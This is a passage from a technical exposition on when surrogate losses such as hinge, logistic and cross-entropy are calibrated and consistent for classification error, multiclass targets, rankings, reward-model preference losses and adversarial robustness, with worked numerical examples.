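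No larger function could replace $\psi$ in an inequality of this form. For any $\theta$, Bartlett and colleagues construct a distribution on two inputs and a predictor whose excess error is exactly $\theta$ and whose excess surrogate risk is as close to $\psi(\theta)$ as we like. They choose the two inputs so that the mixture has the lowest possible surrogate risk, as in the example with the odd loss, and the predictor mislabels both.

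For a convex loss, a single input is enough to show how much classification error a small surrogate error allows. Suppose the input's label is positive with probability 0.5706 and the model's score is just below zero. The model predicts the negative label and is wrong 57.1% of the time, while the lowest possible error rate is 42.9%. Its logistic risk is almost exactly $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, and the minimum is 0.683. So a model's logistic risk can be within about 0.01 of the minimum while its error rate is 14.1 percentage points above the minimum.

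### What an excess of 0.01 guarantees for four losses

To find $\psi$ for a convex loss, we only need its value at margin zero and its lowest conditional risk, $H(\eta)$. The *truncated quadratic* loss, $\max(0, 1-m)^2$, is the square of the hinge loss and equals 1 at margin zero. Its conditional risk is lowest at the score $2\eta - 1$, where $H(\eta) = 4\eta(1-\eta)$. Substituting $\eta = (1+\theta)/2$ gives $1 - \theta^2$, so $\psi(\theta) = 1 - (1 - \theta^2) = \theta^2$.

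The same substitution turns $2\min(\eta, 1-\eta)$ into $1-\theta$ for the hinge loss and $2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}$ into $\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ for the exponential loss. For the logistic loss, the lowest conditional risk is the binary entropy, $h(\eta) = -\eta\ln\eta - (1-\eta)\ln(1-\eta)$, which measures how unpredictable the label is.

| Loss | ψ(θ) | Highest possible excess error when excess surrogate risk is 0.01 | Excess surrogate risk needed to guarantee at most 1% excess error |
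|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Truncated quadratic | θ² | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.141 | 0.00005 |
| Logistic | ln 2 − h((1 + θ)/2) | 0.141 | 0.00005 |

Some of the differences come from the choice of units. Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies $\psi$ by the same constant, which changes how much excess error a given excess risk allows. If we measure the logistic loss in bits, by dividing it by $\ln 2$, an excess risk of 0.01 allows an excess error of about 0.118 instead of 0.141. But no choice of units changes the shape of $\psi$. To halve the guaranteed excess error, we have to halve the excess hinge risk but cut the excess logistic risk to about a quarter.

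With this function, sharing an objective becomes a matter of degree. Cutting the excess logistic risk from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers the limit on excess error from 14.1 to 10.0 points, but the actual error rate may rise if it started well below the limit. The guarantee still holds in only one direction, as Model C showed.

The guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. Suppose a spam filter is worth using only if its error rate is within one percentage point of the best possible. An excess logistic risk of 0.01 doesn't guarantee that. An excess of 0.00005 does, but it is hard to measure. If the loss on individual messages has a standard deviation of 0.5, we need about 100 million test messages to estimate its average with a standard error of 0.00005. We would also have to know the lowest possible logistic risk, which depends on the unknown label probabilities.

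### Why smooth losses have a square-root rate

The worst cases involve nearly balanced labels, for which the best score under a smooth loss is close to zero. Near zero, we can approximate the conditional risk by a parabola. With $\theta = 2\eta - 1 > 0$,

$$C_\eta(\alpha) \approx \phi(0) + \theta\,\phi'(0)\,\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\phi''(0)\,\alpha^2.$$

If the curvature $\phi''(0)$ is positive, the lowest point is at $\alpha = \theta\,|\phi'(0)|/\phi''(0)$, and its depth below $\phi(0)$ is

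$$\psi(\theta) \approx \frac{\phi'(0)^2}{2\,\phi''(0)}\,\theta^2.$$

This gives $\theta^2/2$ for the logistic and exponential losses and $\theta^2$ for the truncated quadratic. As the labels become more balanced, the downward slope at zero gets gentler and the lowest point moves closer to zero. The slope and the distance to the lowest point are both proportional to $\theta$, so the depth is proportional to $\theta^2$. The hinge loss has no curvature between −1 and 1, so its conditional risk falls in a straight line with slope $-\theta$ until the score reaches 1, however small $\theta$ is, which makes the depth $\theta$.

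When $\psi$ is quadratic near zero, the bound on the excess error is proportional to the square root of the excess surrogate risk, so it is called a square-root rate. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proves that this rate holds for every convex margin loss that is twice continuously differentiable and has negative slope and positive curvature at zero. The proof makes the parabola argument rigorous by showing that the best score is unique for small $\theta$ and grows in proportion to $\theta$, then using upper and lower bounds on the curvature to confine $\psi$ between two multiples of $\theta^2$.

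According to Mao and colleagues, Frongillo and Waggoner had shown in 2021 that guarantees for such losses can't be better than square-root, under somewhat stronger conditions, and that consistent piecewise-linear losses have linear guarantees. Mao and colleagues also extend the square-root result to a family of multiclass losses that includes cross-entropy.

### When few labels are close to even

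A quadratic $\psi$ is a serious limitation only if many inputs have nearly balanced labels, and the spam filter has no such inputs. As with the hinge loss earlier, we can calculate how much each mistake adds to the excess logistic risk. Mislabelling the invoice messages adds at least 0.041 (half of 0.082), and mislabelling the others adds more. A filter with an excess logistic risk of 0.01 therefore labels both groups correctly and has no excess error, although the general guarantee allows up to 14.1 points.

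More generally, suppose $|2\eta - 1|$ is at least some positive $\theta_0$ at every input. Because $\psi(\theta)/\theta$ never decreases as $\theta$ grows, we get

$$R_T(f) - R_T^* \;\le\; \frac{\theta_0}{\psi(\theta_0)}\,\big(R_S(f) - R_S^*\big),$$

which is linear for every calibrated loss. When labels are perfectly predictable, $\theta_0 = 1$ and the factor for the logistic loss is $1/\ln 2 \approx 1.44$. An average logistic loss of 0.01 then guarantees an error rate of at most 1.44%.

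Bartlett and colleagues also cover distributions between these extremes, using a condition due to Mammen and Tsybakov. For some constants $c$ and $\beta$, the share of inputs whose $\eta$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of one half, without being exactly one half, must be at most $c\,\varepsilon^\beta$. A larger $\beta$ means fewer close calls. For losses with a quadratic $\psi$, the limit on the excess error is then proportional to

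$$\big(R_S(f) - R_S^*\big)^{1/(2-\kappa)}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

When $\beta = 0$, there is no restriction and the exponent is 1/2. If the values of $\eta$ are spread evenly around one half, $\beta$ is 1 and the exponent is 2/3. As $\beta$ grows, the exponent approaches 1. We don't need to know $\beta$ to get the better exponent, since the training procedure stays the same. The hinge loss already has a linear guarantee, so the refinement doesn't improve its rate.

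### Why the better guarantee may belong to the worse loss

The function $\psi$ converts excess surrogate risk into excess error, but it can't be used to predict how much excess surrogate risk will remain after training. The 0–1 loss has $\psi(\theta) = \theta$, the same as the hinge loss, even though it is the loss we were trying to avoid minimizing. The sigmoid loss also has this $\psi$, and training with it barely corrects confident mistakes.

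That amount also depends on the loss, and curvature can reduce it. Bartlett and colleagues show that with $n$ training examples and a suitably simple convex class of predictors, the surrogate risk of the trained model can approach the best in the class at a rate of about $1/n$ if the loss is curved enough. For much flatter losses, their guaranteed rate approaches $1/\sqrt{n}$. In their simulations with ten features and up to 10,000 examples, the excess surrogate risk of two strongly curved losses fell at close to the predicted $1/n$, and the results for a flatter loss were roughly compatible with the predicted $n^{-0.7}$.

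Converting $1/n$ at a square-root rate gives $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same as converting $1/\sqrt{n}$ at a linear rate, so on these bounds the curved loss's faster estimation gives it no advantage after conversion. With little label noise, the conversion improves, and the curved loss can have the faster overall rate.

Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014), in *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates*, make the general point that the ψ inequality provides insufficient guidance for choosing a loss, because it leaves out both the effect of the loss on the excess surrogate risk and the cost of optimization. They study a smoothed hinge loss,

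$$\phi(m) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\!\big(1 + e^{\gamma(1-m)}\big),$$

which approaches the hinge loss as $\gamma$ grows. They prove that $\psi(\theta) \ge \theta - \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\theta}$, so their guarantee weakens as the loss gets smoother. However, a smoother loss is easier to optimize. After $k$ steps of an accelerated gradient method, their limit on the remaining optimization error is proportional to $\gamma/k^2$. Their bound on the error from having a finite sample also improves with smoothness.

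Mahdavi and colleagues combine all three effects and show that a suitable amount of smoothing gives a bound on the excess error that falls faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, but only when the best hinge risk is small and the sample is not too large. The best hinge risk is small, for instance, when a classifier can separate nearly all the data with a margin. Beyond a certain sample size, the bound returns to about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

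The smoothed hinge loss also shows how little we can learn from a rate about the errors we care about. For any finite $\gamma$, it meets the conditions of Mao and colleagues and has a square-root rate. But with $\gamma = 10$, the exact formula for $\psi$ gives about 0.0051 at $\theta = 0.01$, which is half the hinge loss's value and about a hundred times the logistic loss's. $\psi$ is quadratic only at excess errors below roughly 0.005%, a level hardly anyone would try to guarantee.

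### Linear-core surrogates

The square-root result leaves room for a smooth loss with no curvature at zero. *Linear-Core Surrogates* constructs such losses by using a straight line with slope −1 for margins between −1 and 1 and attaching smooth tails on both sides. With tails from the logistic loss, the result is

$$\phi(m) = \begin{cases}
2\ln(1+e^{-1-m}) + 2 & \text{if } m < -1,\\
1 - m + 2\ln 2 & \text{if } -1 \le m \le 1,\\
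2\ln(1+e^{1-m}) & \text{if } m > 1.
\end{cases}$$

The slopes match where the pieces meet, so the loss is convex and differentiable everywhere. The paper also claims that the second derivative is continuous for some choices of tail, but it jumps at ±1 in both this version and the one with exponential tails.

The linear guarantee follows from the straight part of the loss, where the conditional risk falls with slope $-\theta$. A score of 1 already has a conditional risk of $\phi(0) - \theta$, so $\psi(\theta) \ge \theta$, and the excess error is at most the excess surrogate risk. With logistic tails, the best score is slightly further out, at 1 plus the log-odds when $\eta > 1/2$, and $\psi(\theta)$ is $\theta$ plus twice the logistic loss's value.

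This simple form of the guarantee applies when the predictor can be any measurable function. The paper also proves a version with extra gap terms for restricted classes that can produce every real score at each input.

The paper presents these losses as the first explicit smooth family with such linear guarantees. According to the paper, Cao and colleagues obtained linear bounds in 2025 for smooth convex losses defined through an optimization problem, and their two-class loss is a special case of the new family. Combining smoothness with linear guarantees is useful because gradient descent on a smooth convex function gets within about $1/T$ of the minimum after $T$ steps, compared with $1/\sqrt{T}$ for the standard method on the hinge loss.

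The new result doesn't contradict that of Mao and colleagues, which requires positive curvature at zero. The paper's introduction mistakenly attributes the slow rate of ordinary smooth losses to "vanishing curvature", but its later discussion correctly explains that the rate comes from curvature that does not vanish.

The narrower the straight part of the loss, the weaker the guarantee. If it runs from $-\tau$ to $\tau$, the excess error is guaranteed to be at most the excess surrogate risk divided by $\tau$. With logistic tails, $\psi(\theta)$ is approximately $\tau\theta + \theta^2$ for small $\theta$, so the linear term dominates only when $\theta$ is smaller than $\tau$. The paper tests values down to $\tau = 10^{-5}$ and finds that the curve for the smallest follows the square-root pattern of the logistic loss. The loss with $\tau = 10^{-5}$ still has a linear rate in the limit, but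 guaranteeing at most 1% excess error requires an excess surrogate risk of about 0.0001. The smoothed hinge loss with $\gamma = 10$ has a square-root rate, yet it gives the same guarantee at about fifty times that excess surrogate risk.

These curves and the paper's main comparison of rates come from direct calculation on a single input with label probability $1/2 + \delta$, for $\delta$ between 0.0001 and 0.1. No model is trained, so the calculation illustrates the theorem but doesn't show that training benefits.

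The paper trains models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, after corrupting the labels in a way that mostly affects ambiguous images. At a noise rate of 30%, a version of the loss that is linear for all margins below 1 reaches 80.5% test accuracy, compared with 77.8% for cross-entropy. The gain is about one percentage point at 20% noise and 2.4 points at 60%. The table includes no measure of variation between runs.

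The proposed explanation is that the loss has a constant gradient on misclassified and borderline examples, which keeps the model from adjusting its decision boundary to fit wrong labels. This mechanism is different from the linear rate. A hinge-type loss has both properties, but the experiment doesn't include one, so we can't tell whether the smooth tail contributed anything.

In sequence-labelling experiments with 400 possible labels, the new loss was 23 times faster per batch than a structured support vector machine. After the researchers inflated the number of labels to 4,000, it reached a target accuracy 17.4 times faster than a conditional random field, a standard probabilistic model for sequences. These gains come from sampling pairs of outputs instead of computing exactly over all label transitions, so they aren't evidence for the linear rate either.

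## Repeating the check for many classes, rankings and robust error

So far the filter has had two classes, and the sign of the score has given the label. Suppose it now has to sort messages into low, normal and high priority. It outputs three scores, $u = (u_1, u_2, u_3)$, and we need a *decoding rule* to turn them into a decision. Most people pick the class with the highest score, but this is wrong for some targets, so whether a surrogate passes the check also depends on the target and the decoding rule.

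### Calibration for a general target

Let $p_y$ be the probability of class $y$ at an input, $S(u, y)$ the surrogate loss, and $T(t, y)$ the target loss for making decision $t$ when the label is $y$. Decisions can include options other than the classes, such as the filter leaving a message for the user to sort. A decision is optimal at $p$ if it has the lowest expected target loss, $\sum_y p_y\,T(t,y)$.

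Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, call a surrogate calibrated for $T$ if there is a decoding rule $d$ such that, for every $p$,

$$\inf_{u\,:\,d(u)\text{ not optimal at }p}\ \sum_y p_y\,S(u,y) \;>\; \inf_u\ \sum_y p_y\,S(u,y).$$

This condition again compares $H^-$ with $H$, but replaces "the wrong sign" with "scores that decode to a worse decision". As in the binary case, they prove that the condition holds exactly when, for every distribution, target risk approaches its minimum whenever surrogate risk does.

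The rule $d$ depends only on the scores, not on the probabilities. If the same scores are best at two different $p$, and no single decision is optimal at both, then every decoding rule fails, as happened with the kinked loss.

### The Crammer–Singer loss

The hinge loss has several extensions to many classes. A popular one, due to Crammer and Singer, is

$$S(u,y) = \max_{y' \neq y}\,\big(1 - (u_y - u_{y'})\big)_+,$$

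where $(z)_+$ means $\max(0,z)$. The loss is zero when the true class has a score at least 1 above every other score. With two classes it is the ordinary hinge loss, applied to the difference between the scores.

Suppose a message has low, normal and high priority with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If all three scores are equal, the loss is 1 whatever the label. If we raise the first score by $t$, up to 1, the loss falls to $1 - t$ when the label is "low" and rises to $1 + t$ otherwise, so the conditional risk is

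$$0.4\,(1-t) + 0.6\,(1+t) = 1 + 0.2\,t.$$

Raising the score of the likeliest class makes things worse.

No other scores do better. Say class $j$ has the highest score, and its lead over the runner-up is $g$. The loss is $(1-g)_+$ if $j$ is the label and at least $1+g$ if it isn't. For leads up to 1, the conditional risk is therefore at least

$$p_j(1-g) + (1-p_j)(1+g) = 1 + (1-2p_j)\,g,$$

which is above 1 for any positive lead if $p_j < 1/2$. Larger leads cost even more. If two classes tie for first place and the third is lower, the loss is still 1 for the first two and more than 1 for the third. So equal scores are the unique best choice, apart from adding the same constant to all three. They are also the best choice at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, where the likeliest class is a different one, so no decoding rule can identify it in both cases.

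The same formula shows that the problem goes away if $p_j > 1/2$. The risk then falls as the lead grows, and the best scores put class $j$ exactly 1 above all the others. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, 2016) reports that the loss is consistent when the top class has probability at least 1/2. Strictly, the probability has to be above 1/2, because at exactly 1/2 equal scores are also among the best. With two classes, the more likely one always has probability above 1/2 unless they are tied, so the binary hinge loss doesn't have this problem. The problem also doesn't arise when labels have no noise, which is one reason the loss can still work well on cleanly labelled data.

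### Other targets for the same scores

Suppose the filter can also leave a message for the user to sort, with a penalty of 1/2, compared with 1 for a wrong label. For our message, the best guess has an expected penalty of 0.6, so abstaining is better. Abstaining is optimal when no class has probability above 1/2, which is exactly when the best Crammer–Singer scores are all equal. Equal scores don't show which class is most probable, but the filter doesn't need to know that to abstain, as it would under the 0–1 loss. The Crammer–Singer loss is therefore calibrated for this target if the filter abstains when the top score leads the second by less than 1/2 and otherwise picks the top class. A related target, used in learning to defer, lets the classifier hand the input to an expert.

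Alternatively, the target could be the distance between the predicted and true priority, so that calling a high-priority message "low" has a loss of 2. The optimal decision is then the median class, which is "low" or "high" if that class has probability at least 1/2, and "normal" otherwise. If equal scores are decoded as "normal", Crammer–Singer passes the check again, as Ramaswamy and Agarwal prove for three classes.

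They also analyse the surrogate $|u - y|$, where $u$ is a single score and $y$ is the class number, from 1 to 3. The best score is the median, so rounding $u$ gives the right decision for the distance target. For our message, the best score is $u = 2$. But $u = 2$ is also best when "normal" has probability 0.9, so we can't tell from the score whether to abstain or which class is most likely.

The third surrogate in the table is the multinomial logistic loss, another name for cross-entropy, $-u_y + \ln\sum_k e^{u_k}$. Setting the derivatives of its conditional risk to zero gives

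$$\frac{e^{u_y}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}} = p_y \quad \text{for every class } y.$$

So the best scores are the logarithms of the probabilities, up to a constant, and the most likely class has the highest score. For our message, that score exceeds the next highest by $\ln(0.4/0.3) \approx 0.29$.

| Target | Best decision at 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Crammer–Singer | One score, \|u − y\| | Multinomial logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
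| 0–1 loss | low (expected cost 0.6) | fails | fails | passes |
| Abstaining costs 1/2 | abstain (0.5) | passes | fails | passes |
| Distance | normal (0.7) | passes | passes | passes |

Each "passes" result assumes a decoding rule suited to the target. With the logistic loss, we can compute the class probabilities from the scores and choose the decision with the lowest expected cost, for any costs. If we always picked the top class instead, we would label our message "low", with an expected distance of 0.9 rather than 0.7, and more data or better optimization would not help.

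For this reason, Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2019) treat the surrogate and its decoding rule as one method in *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates*. Their main case is structured prediction, where the output is a sequence, a ranking or some other object with many parts. Suppose a program assigns a tag, 0 or 1, to each of two words, and the correct tags are 00 with probability 0.4, 10 with probability 0.3 and 11 with probability 0.3. The most likely sequence is 00. But the first tag is 1 with probability 0.6, so 10 has fewer wrong tags on average, 0.7 against 0.9 for 00. The better output therefore depends on whether we count wrong sequences or wrong tags.

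Conditional random fields, the probabilistic sequence models mentioned earlier, usually output the sequence with the highest score. Nowak-Vila and colleagues point out that this rule generally leaves them uncalibrated for any specific loss. It doesn't minimize the number of wrong tags, as the example shows, and it may not minimize the number of wrong sequences either, because a typical model only matches the probabilities of neighbouring tags, and many distributions over long sequences have the same ones. The proposed fix keeps training the same but uses the fitted probabilities of the parts to find the output with the lowest expected target loss. This makes the method consistent for any loss that is a sum over the parts the model covers.

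### Hinge losses that can be repaired, and repairs that barely help

For the plain 0–1 loss, changing the surrogate can also restore consistency. Lee, Lin and Wahba's version of the hinge loss requires the scores to sum to zero and penalizes the scores of the wrong classes, with loss $\sum_{k \neq y}(1+u_k)_+$ in the scaling that Ávila Pires and Szepesvári use. When the class probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the best scores are $(2, -1, -1)$, with a conditional risk of 1.8. Equal scores have a risk of 2, and giving the score of 2 to either other class has a risk of 2.1.

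The slope test from the binary case isn't enough to check such losses. If we add $(u_k - \tfrac12)_+$ to each term, the binary version still passes, because the new kink is away from zero. But with three classes of probability 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the best scores become $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1)$. The top two classes tie, and would still tie if we swapped their probabilities.

Weston and Watkins proposed adding up the hinge losses for all the wrong classes instead of taking the largest:

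$$S(u,y) = \sum_{k\neq y}\big(1 - (u_y - u_k)\big)_+.$$

With class probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, this gives the right answer, but with 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 the best scores are $(1, 1, 0)$, so the top two classes again tie. According to Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, Zhang showed that this kind of loss becomes consistent if a smooth increasing function replaces the hinge. The smoothed hinge that Mahdavi and colleagues studied meets this condition for every finite value of its parameter $\gamma$, even values so large that it is almost identical to the hinge loss.

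This consistency gives only a weak guarantee when the surrogate risk is slightly above its minimum. With $\gamma = 1000$, the first score exceeds the second by about 0.00125 at the minimum, so the ranking is correct. But if the two scores are tied near 1, the surrogate risk is only about 0.00004 above its minimum, and an arbitrarily small change then ranks the second class first, which raises the error rate at this input from 55% to 60%. For two classes with the same smoothing, the bound by Mahdavi and colleagues shows that an extra 5 percentage points of error requires an excess surrogate risk of at least 0.047, more than a thousand times as much. Increasing $\gamma$ strengthens the binary guarantee but weakens this one, because the excess risk of the tie shrinks in proportion to $1/\gamma$.

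The multinomial logistic loss doesn't deteriorate like this as classes are added. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that its calibration function is at least $\varepsilon^2/8$ at excess error $\varepsilon$, for any number of classes. The actual value is about $\varepsilon^2/2$, the same as for the binary logistic loss, because the worst case puts all the probability on two classes.

Targets that penalize some mistakes much more than others can be harder. Suppose a program predicts exam marks from 0 to 100 and the target is the absolute error. In an extreme case, a script's correct mark is 100 with probability 0.505 and 0 otherwise. Predicting 0 instead of 100 adds one mark to the error on average. A model that estimates the probabilities of all the marks and is trained on log loss can make this mistake with an excess risk of only 0.00005. If we train 100 binary logistic classifiers instead,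 one for each threshold ("is the mark at least 1?", "at least 2?" and so on), all 100 have to be wrong to make the same mistake, so the total excess is 0.005.

Some of that factor of 100 arises because the two losses are on different scales. The threshold loss sums 100 terms and equals 69.3 when every score is zero, while a model that gives all marks the same probability has a log loss of 4.6. Even so, Nowak-Vila and colleagues obtain a larger lower bound for the threshold method. They use it to explain an earlier experiment by Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort, in which the threshold method seemed to have the larger calibration function.

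Whether a calibration function is too small to be useful depends on how close training can get to the minimum surrogate risk. Nowak-Vila and colleagues combine the calibration function with a bound for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model one example at a time. They follow an approach that Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien introduced for structured prediction in 2017. For a family of smooth surrogates, their bound on the excess target risk shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ examples, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data. The constant also grows with the size of the best score function, which may be large when there are many outputs. A consistent surrogate may therefore need far more data than anyone has before the bound is small enough to be useful.

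### How many scores a convex surrogate needs

The distance target needed one score, while the surrogates that passed the check for the 0–1 loss used three. Ramaswamy and Agarwal define the *convex calibration dimension* of a target as the smallest number of scores a convex surrogate can use and still be calibrated for that target.

With $n$ classes, $n-1$ scores are always enough. They can represent the probabilities of all but one class, and from the probabilities we can work out the best decision for any target. For the 0–1 loss, $n-1$ is also the minimum. A short argument explains why, at least for differentiable surrogates that have a best score. Suppose we use $d$ scores, and $u$ is best when all classes are equally likely. Then the derivatives of the conditional risk are zero at $u$:

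$$\sum_y p_y\,\nabla_u S(u,y) = 0.$$

For fixed $u$, these are $d$ linear equations in the probabilities. If $d < n-1$, we can change the probabilities along at least one direction while still satisfying the equations and keeping their sum at 1. The scores $u$ remain optimal because, by convexity, zero derivatives guarantee a minimum. Moving in opposite ways along this direction makes different classes the most likely, so $u$ would have to decode to both.

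Many targets have more structure than the 0–1 loss and need fewer scores. If a message can have any combination of 20 tags, there are over a million possible outputs, but 20 scores suffice when the target is the number of wrong tags. If the classifier can abstain for a loss of 1/2, the number of scores needed grows at most logarithmically with the number of classes.

Ramaswamy and Agarwal also give a general construction in which the model outputs a mixture of decisions and the surrogate loss is the mixture's average target loss. This surrogate is linear, and therefore convex. The number of scores is the number of dimensions needed to describe how the target loss varies from one decision to another. This can be more than necessary, as it is for the distance target.

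The dimension only determines whether a suitable convex surrogate exists. It doesn't guarantee that the surrogate is easy to minimize, that its calibration function is large, or that decoding is fast.

### Rankings and pairwise preferences

Search engines usually learn one score per document and sort the documents by score. Whether a convex loss can make this consistent depends on how we measure the quality of the ranking:

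- Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives credit for relevant documents, with less credit further down the list.
- Pairwise disagreement counts the pairs of documents that the ranking puts in the wrong order, according to a set of stated preferences.
- Mean average precision (MAP) looks at the position of each relevant document, takes the share of documents up to that point that are relevant, and averages these shares.

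Convex calibrated surrogates with one score per document exist for NDCG. In 2010, Duchi and co-authors showed that several popular surrogates of this form are not calibrated for pairwise disagreement, and conjectured that none is. Calauzènes and co-authors proved in 2012 that no such surrogate is calibrated for either pairwise disagreement or MAP. Ramaswamy and Agarwal report that this result assumes a convex surrogate, one score per document, decoding by sorting, and calibration over all possible label distributions.

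Ramaswamy and Agarwal then removed the assumption about sorting. For $r$ documents, any convex calibrated surrogate for pairwise disagreement needs at least $r(r-1)/2 - 2$ scores, whatever the decoding rule, and $r(r-1)/2$ are enough. With 100 documents, the minimum is therefore between 4,948 and 4,950 scores instead of 100. For MAP, it is between 4,946 and 5,050.

The same obstacle affects pairwise preference losses in language model training. To train a reward model, which scores a language model's answers, developers often ask people to compare two answers at a time and then minimize the logistic loss of the difference between the two scores. This loss is convex and uses one score per answer. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers to a prompt in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% in the order B, C, A. Then A beats each of the other two answers in 60% of comparisons, and B always beats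 C.

If people compare every pair equally often, the derivatives of the loss are zero when each answer's predicted total of wins against its two opponents matches its actual total, which is 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. With C's score fixed at zero, the scores that minimize the loss are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. Sorting by score puts B first, although a majority prefers A to each of the other answers. The order B, A, C disagrees with a person's ranking on 1.0 pairs on average, while the order A, B, C disagrees on only 0.8.

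This result would hold even with unlimited data and a large enough model. But B is the right choice if the target is the average win rate against the other answers, so whether the logistic preference loss is consistent depends on what the scores are for.

In theory, we can fix this by learning one number for each pair of items, how much more often people prefer one to the other, and then finding the ranking that disagrees least with these numbers. With three items, we can check all six orders. For long lists, finding the best order is NP-hard in general, so this fix moves much of the difficulty from training to decoding. We can also choose a target such as NDCG, for which one score per item is enough.

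### Error under small changes to the input

Robust error is a stricter target than the ordinary error rate. An input counts as an error if an adversary can move it at most a distance $\delta$ and get a wrong label. The standard surrogate is the largest value of a margin loss $\phi$ within that distance of the input. Adversarial training usually minimizes this surrogate with a convex $\phi$.

The check at a single input no longer applies directly, because the loss at $x$ depends on the scores at every point nearby. Suppose a distribution has two equally likely inputs, $a$ and $b$, less than $\delta$ apart, and both labels are equally likely at each input. A classifier that gives both inputs the same label has an adversarial error of 50%, the lowest possible. If the score is instead $1/n$ at $a$ and $-1/n$ at $b$, the adversary can always choose the point whose score has the wrong sign, so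 the adversarial error is 100%. The worst-case logistic loss is then $\ln(1+e^{1/n})$, so as $n$ grows the surrogate risk approaches its minimum, $\ln 2$, while the adversarial error stays at 100%.

Every convex loss has this problem. For a coin-flip label, the conditional risk is the average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$, which by convexity is never less than $\phi(0)$, so scores close to zero are nearly optimal. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that this is the only obstruction. Over all measurable functions and all distributions, a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

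$$H(1/2) < \phi(0),$$

where $H(1/2)$ is the lowest conditional risk for a coin-flip label, as before. Under this condition, the best scores stay a fixed distance away from zero for every $\eta$, so small scores of mixed sign are no longer nearly optimal.

One repair is the $\rho$-margin loss, which is 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 at margin $\rho$ and stays there. Its value at zero is 1, but when the label is a coin flip, a score of $\rho$ has a conditional risk of only 1/2. The sigmoid loss is also nonconvex, but it fails because its conditional risk for a coin-flip label is 1 at every score. Shifting its curve to the right makes it pass.

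How much this matters depends on the data. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) studies the distributions on which losses with $H(1/2) = \phi(0)$ fail, and *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* gives the criterion for consistency. Under regularity conditions, such a loss is consistent on a distribution exactly when the classifier with the lowest adversarial error is unique, apart from differences that don't affect the error. In the two-point example, "always positive" and "always negative" are both optimal, but a classifier that mixes them is much worse. By contrast, if some classifier labels every input correctly under every allowed change, the worst-case logistic risk can approach zero. Each adversarial error has a logistic loss of at least $\ln 2$, so as the risk approaches zero, the adversarial error must too.

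That last argument requires scores that can grow without limit, which many models don't allow. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) prove that the worst-case version of a convex, non-increasing loss is not calibrated within a hypothesis class $H$ if $H$ contains the zero function and, for every input, a function that is positive at all points within $\delta$ of it and another that is negative at all of them. Neural networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units meet these conditions if inputs within $\delta$ of the origin are excluded. Calibration fails because, when both labels are equally likely, the zero function minimizes the surrogate but counts as an error under either label.

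The $\rho$-margin loss does better on this test, and its worst-case version is calibrated for these networks if their output weights can be arbitrarily large. But calibration at each input doesn't guarantee consistency here. For linear models $w \cdot x$ with $w$ of length 1, Awasthi and colleagues prove that no continuous margin loss, convex or not, is consistent with the adversarial error on all distributions. In their proof, they label points on a disk with a linear classifier and then flip some of the labels, more often in some places than in others. The original classifier still has the lowest adversarial error, but minimizing the surrogate leads to a classifier far from it. This result contradicted a published claim by Bao and co-authors, who had inferred consistency from calibration.

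Awasthi and colleagues show that the $\rho$-margin loss is consistent under extra conditions, including that $H$ contains a minimizer of the surrogate risk. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) states that their positive results assume realizability and seem to require an adversarial Bayes risk of zero. A user would therefore need to know that some classifier is both accurate and robust on the data before relying on the guarantee.

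## Repeating the check for the models that can actually be learned

When we checked a single input, we could choose its score freely, but a trained model computes all its scores from the same parameters. In the linear filter with the features "invoice" and "urgent", raising the weight on "urgent" also raises the score of messages that contain both words, even if those are rarely spam.

Unless the model class contains the surrogate's ideal scores, training has to trade off the loss at some inputs against the loss at others. Calibration only compares scores at the same input, so it doesn't guarantee that the trade-off with the lowest surrogate loss also has the lowest error rate.

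### H-consistency

For a restricted class $H$, we compare a model with the best member of $H$. Write $R^*_{S,H}$ and $R^*_{T,H}$ for the lowest surrogate and target risks in the class. A surrogate is *H-consistent* if, for every distribution and every sequence $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ in $H$,

$$R_S(f_i) \to R^*_{S,H} \quad\text{implies}\quad R_T(f_i) \to R^*_{T,H}.$$

When $H$ contains all measurable functions, H-consistency is the same as Bayes consistency. For smaller classes, neither property implies the other. If $H$ has a single member, every surrogate is H-consistent, even if it isn't calibrated. A calibrated loss can also fail to be H-consistent, and this can happen with only four inputs and a linear score.

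### Four points on a line

Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, place most of the data near zero and a few points far away with the opposite pattern of labels. With 10% of the data far away and the rest at a distance of 0.05, the distribution is:

| Input x | Label | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | + | 5% |
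| −0.05 | − | 45% |
| 0.05 | + | 45% |
| 1 | − | 5% |

The score is $wx + b$. The best linear rule predicts + to the right of zero and − to the left. It is wrong only on the two far points, so its error rate is 10%.

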